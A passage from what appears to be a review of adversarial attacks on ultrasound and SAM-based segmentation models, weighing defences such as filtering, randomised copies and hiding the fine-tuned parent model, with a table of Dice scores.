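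Dietrich and McShannon (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, measured this on a U-Net, a common type of segmentation network, using one frame from each of 31 ultrasound clips. One attack added speckle, the grainy noise typical of ultrasound, near the edge of the predicted nodule. The other altered a band of middle spatial frequencies. The table gives mean Dice on a scale from 0 to 1.

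| Defence | No attack | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Random resizing and blurring, averaged over five copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Fixed blur and median filter | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Weighted vote over five randomly altered copies | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The fixed filter recovered about 36% of the accuracy lost to the speckle attack and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. None of the defences produced a statistically significant improvement against the frequency attack. With only 31 images, the study had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as those it observed, so this result is inconclusive. The filters helped the model find more of the nodule, but it also marked more healthy tissue as nodule, so the Dice score barely changed.

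These attacks differ greatly from those computed on SAM. The attacker queried the model 500 times per image and used the correct mask to guide the search. The speckle attack changed some pixels by about 69 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, far more than a budget of 10 allows. The U-Net was not fine-tuned from a pre-trained model, and Dietrich and McShannon did not let the attacker adapt to the defences. The study shows that a filter can need little computation, but it does not show that a filter would protect SAMed from UMI-GRAT.

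The tests on SAM and its successors provide little evidence about filtering, because they used unsuitable operations. *DarkSAM* reports that its attack survived changes in brightness and contrast, but these don't remove a fine pattern. The papers on SAM 2 and SAM 3 used changes in colour saturation and simulated splashes on the lens. On SAM 3, the strongest of these lowered mIoU on clean images from about 70% to 40%, while mIoU on attacked images stayed below 15%.

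Zhou, Li and colleagues tested a more relevant range of image operations on classifiers, including several kinds of blur and JPEG compression. Even at the highest of five strengths, the AdvEncoder attack's success rate stayed above 40% with every operation. The PAP attack's stayed above 55% with everything except Gaussian blur. Strong filtering also lowered accuracy on clean images.

Random transformations make it harder for the attacker to predict the exact image the model will receive, but attacks such as BSR and T-RA already average their gradients over randomly altered copies. An attacker could include the operator's transformations among those alterations.

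Slightly altered random copies of a scan may be more useful for warning of an attack, since the software wouldn't have to recover the right mask. Dietrich and McShannon suggest sending the scan to a person when the model's outputs for the copies disagree, but they did not test how many attacks this would catch.

### Concealing the parent

A developer could keep secret that a model was fine-tuned from SAM. This might help if the attacker then computed perturbations on an unrelated model, since perturbations computed on CLIP rarely fooled other image-text models. Zhou, Li and colleagues also found that Gen-AF's models resisted perturbations more easily when the attacker's encoder had different pre-training data.

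Developers can hide which model they fine-tuned, but an attacker can guess that it was SAM. Hiding only the encoder's size protects even less, since the UMI-GRAT attack, computed on SAM's ViT-B version, still left the ViT-H version too inaccurate to be useful.

Secrecy also has a drawback for the operator, because a hospital that doesn't know its software was fine-tuned from SAM can't tell whether a newly published attack on SAM affects it. A supplier could tell its customers privately which model it fine-tuned and keep the exact preprocessing out of public documents, since an attacker would find the preprocessing harder to guess than the model.
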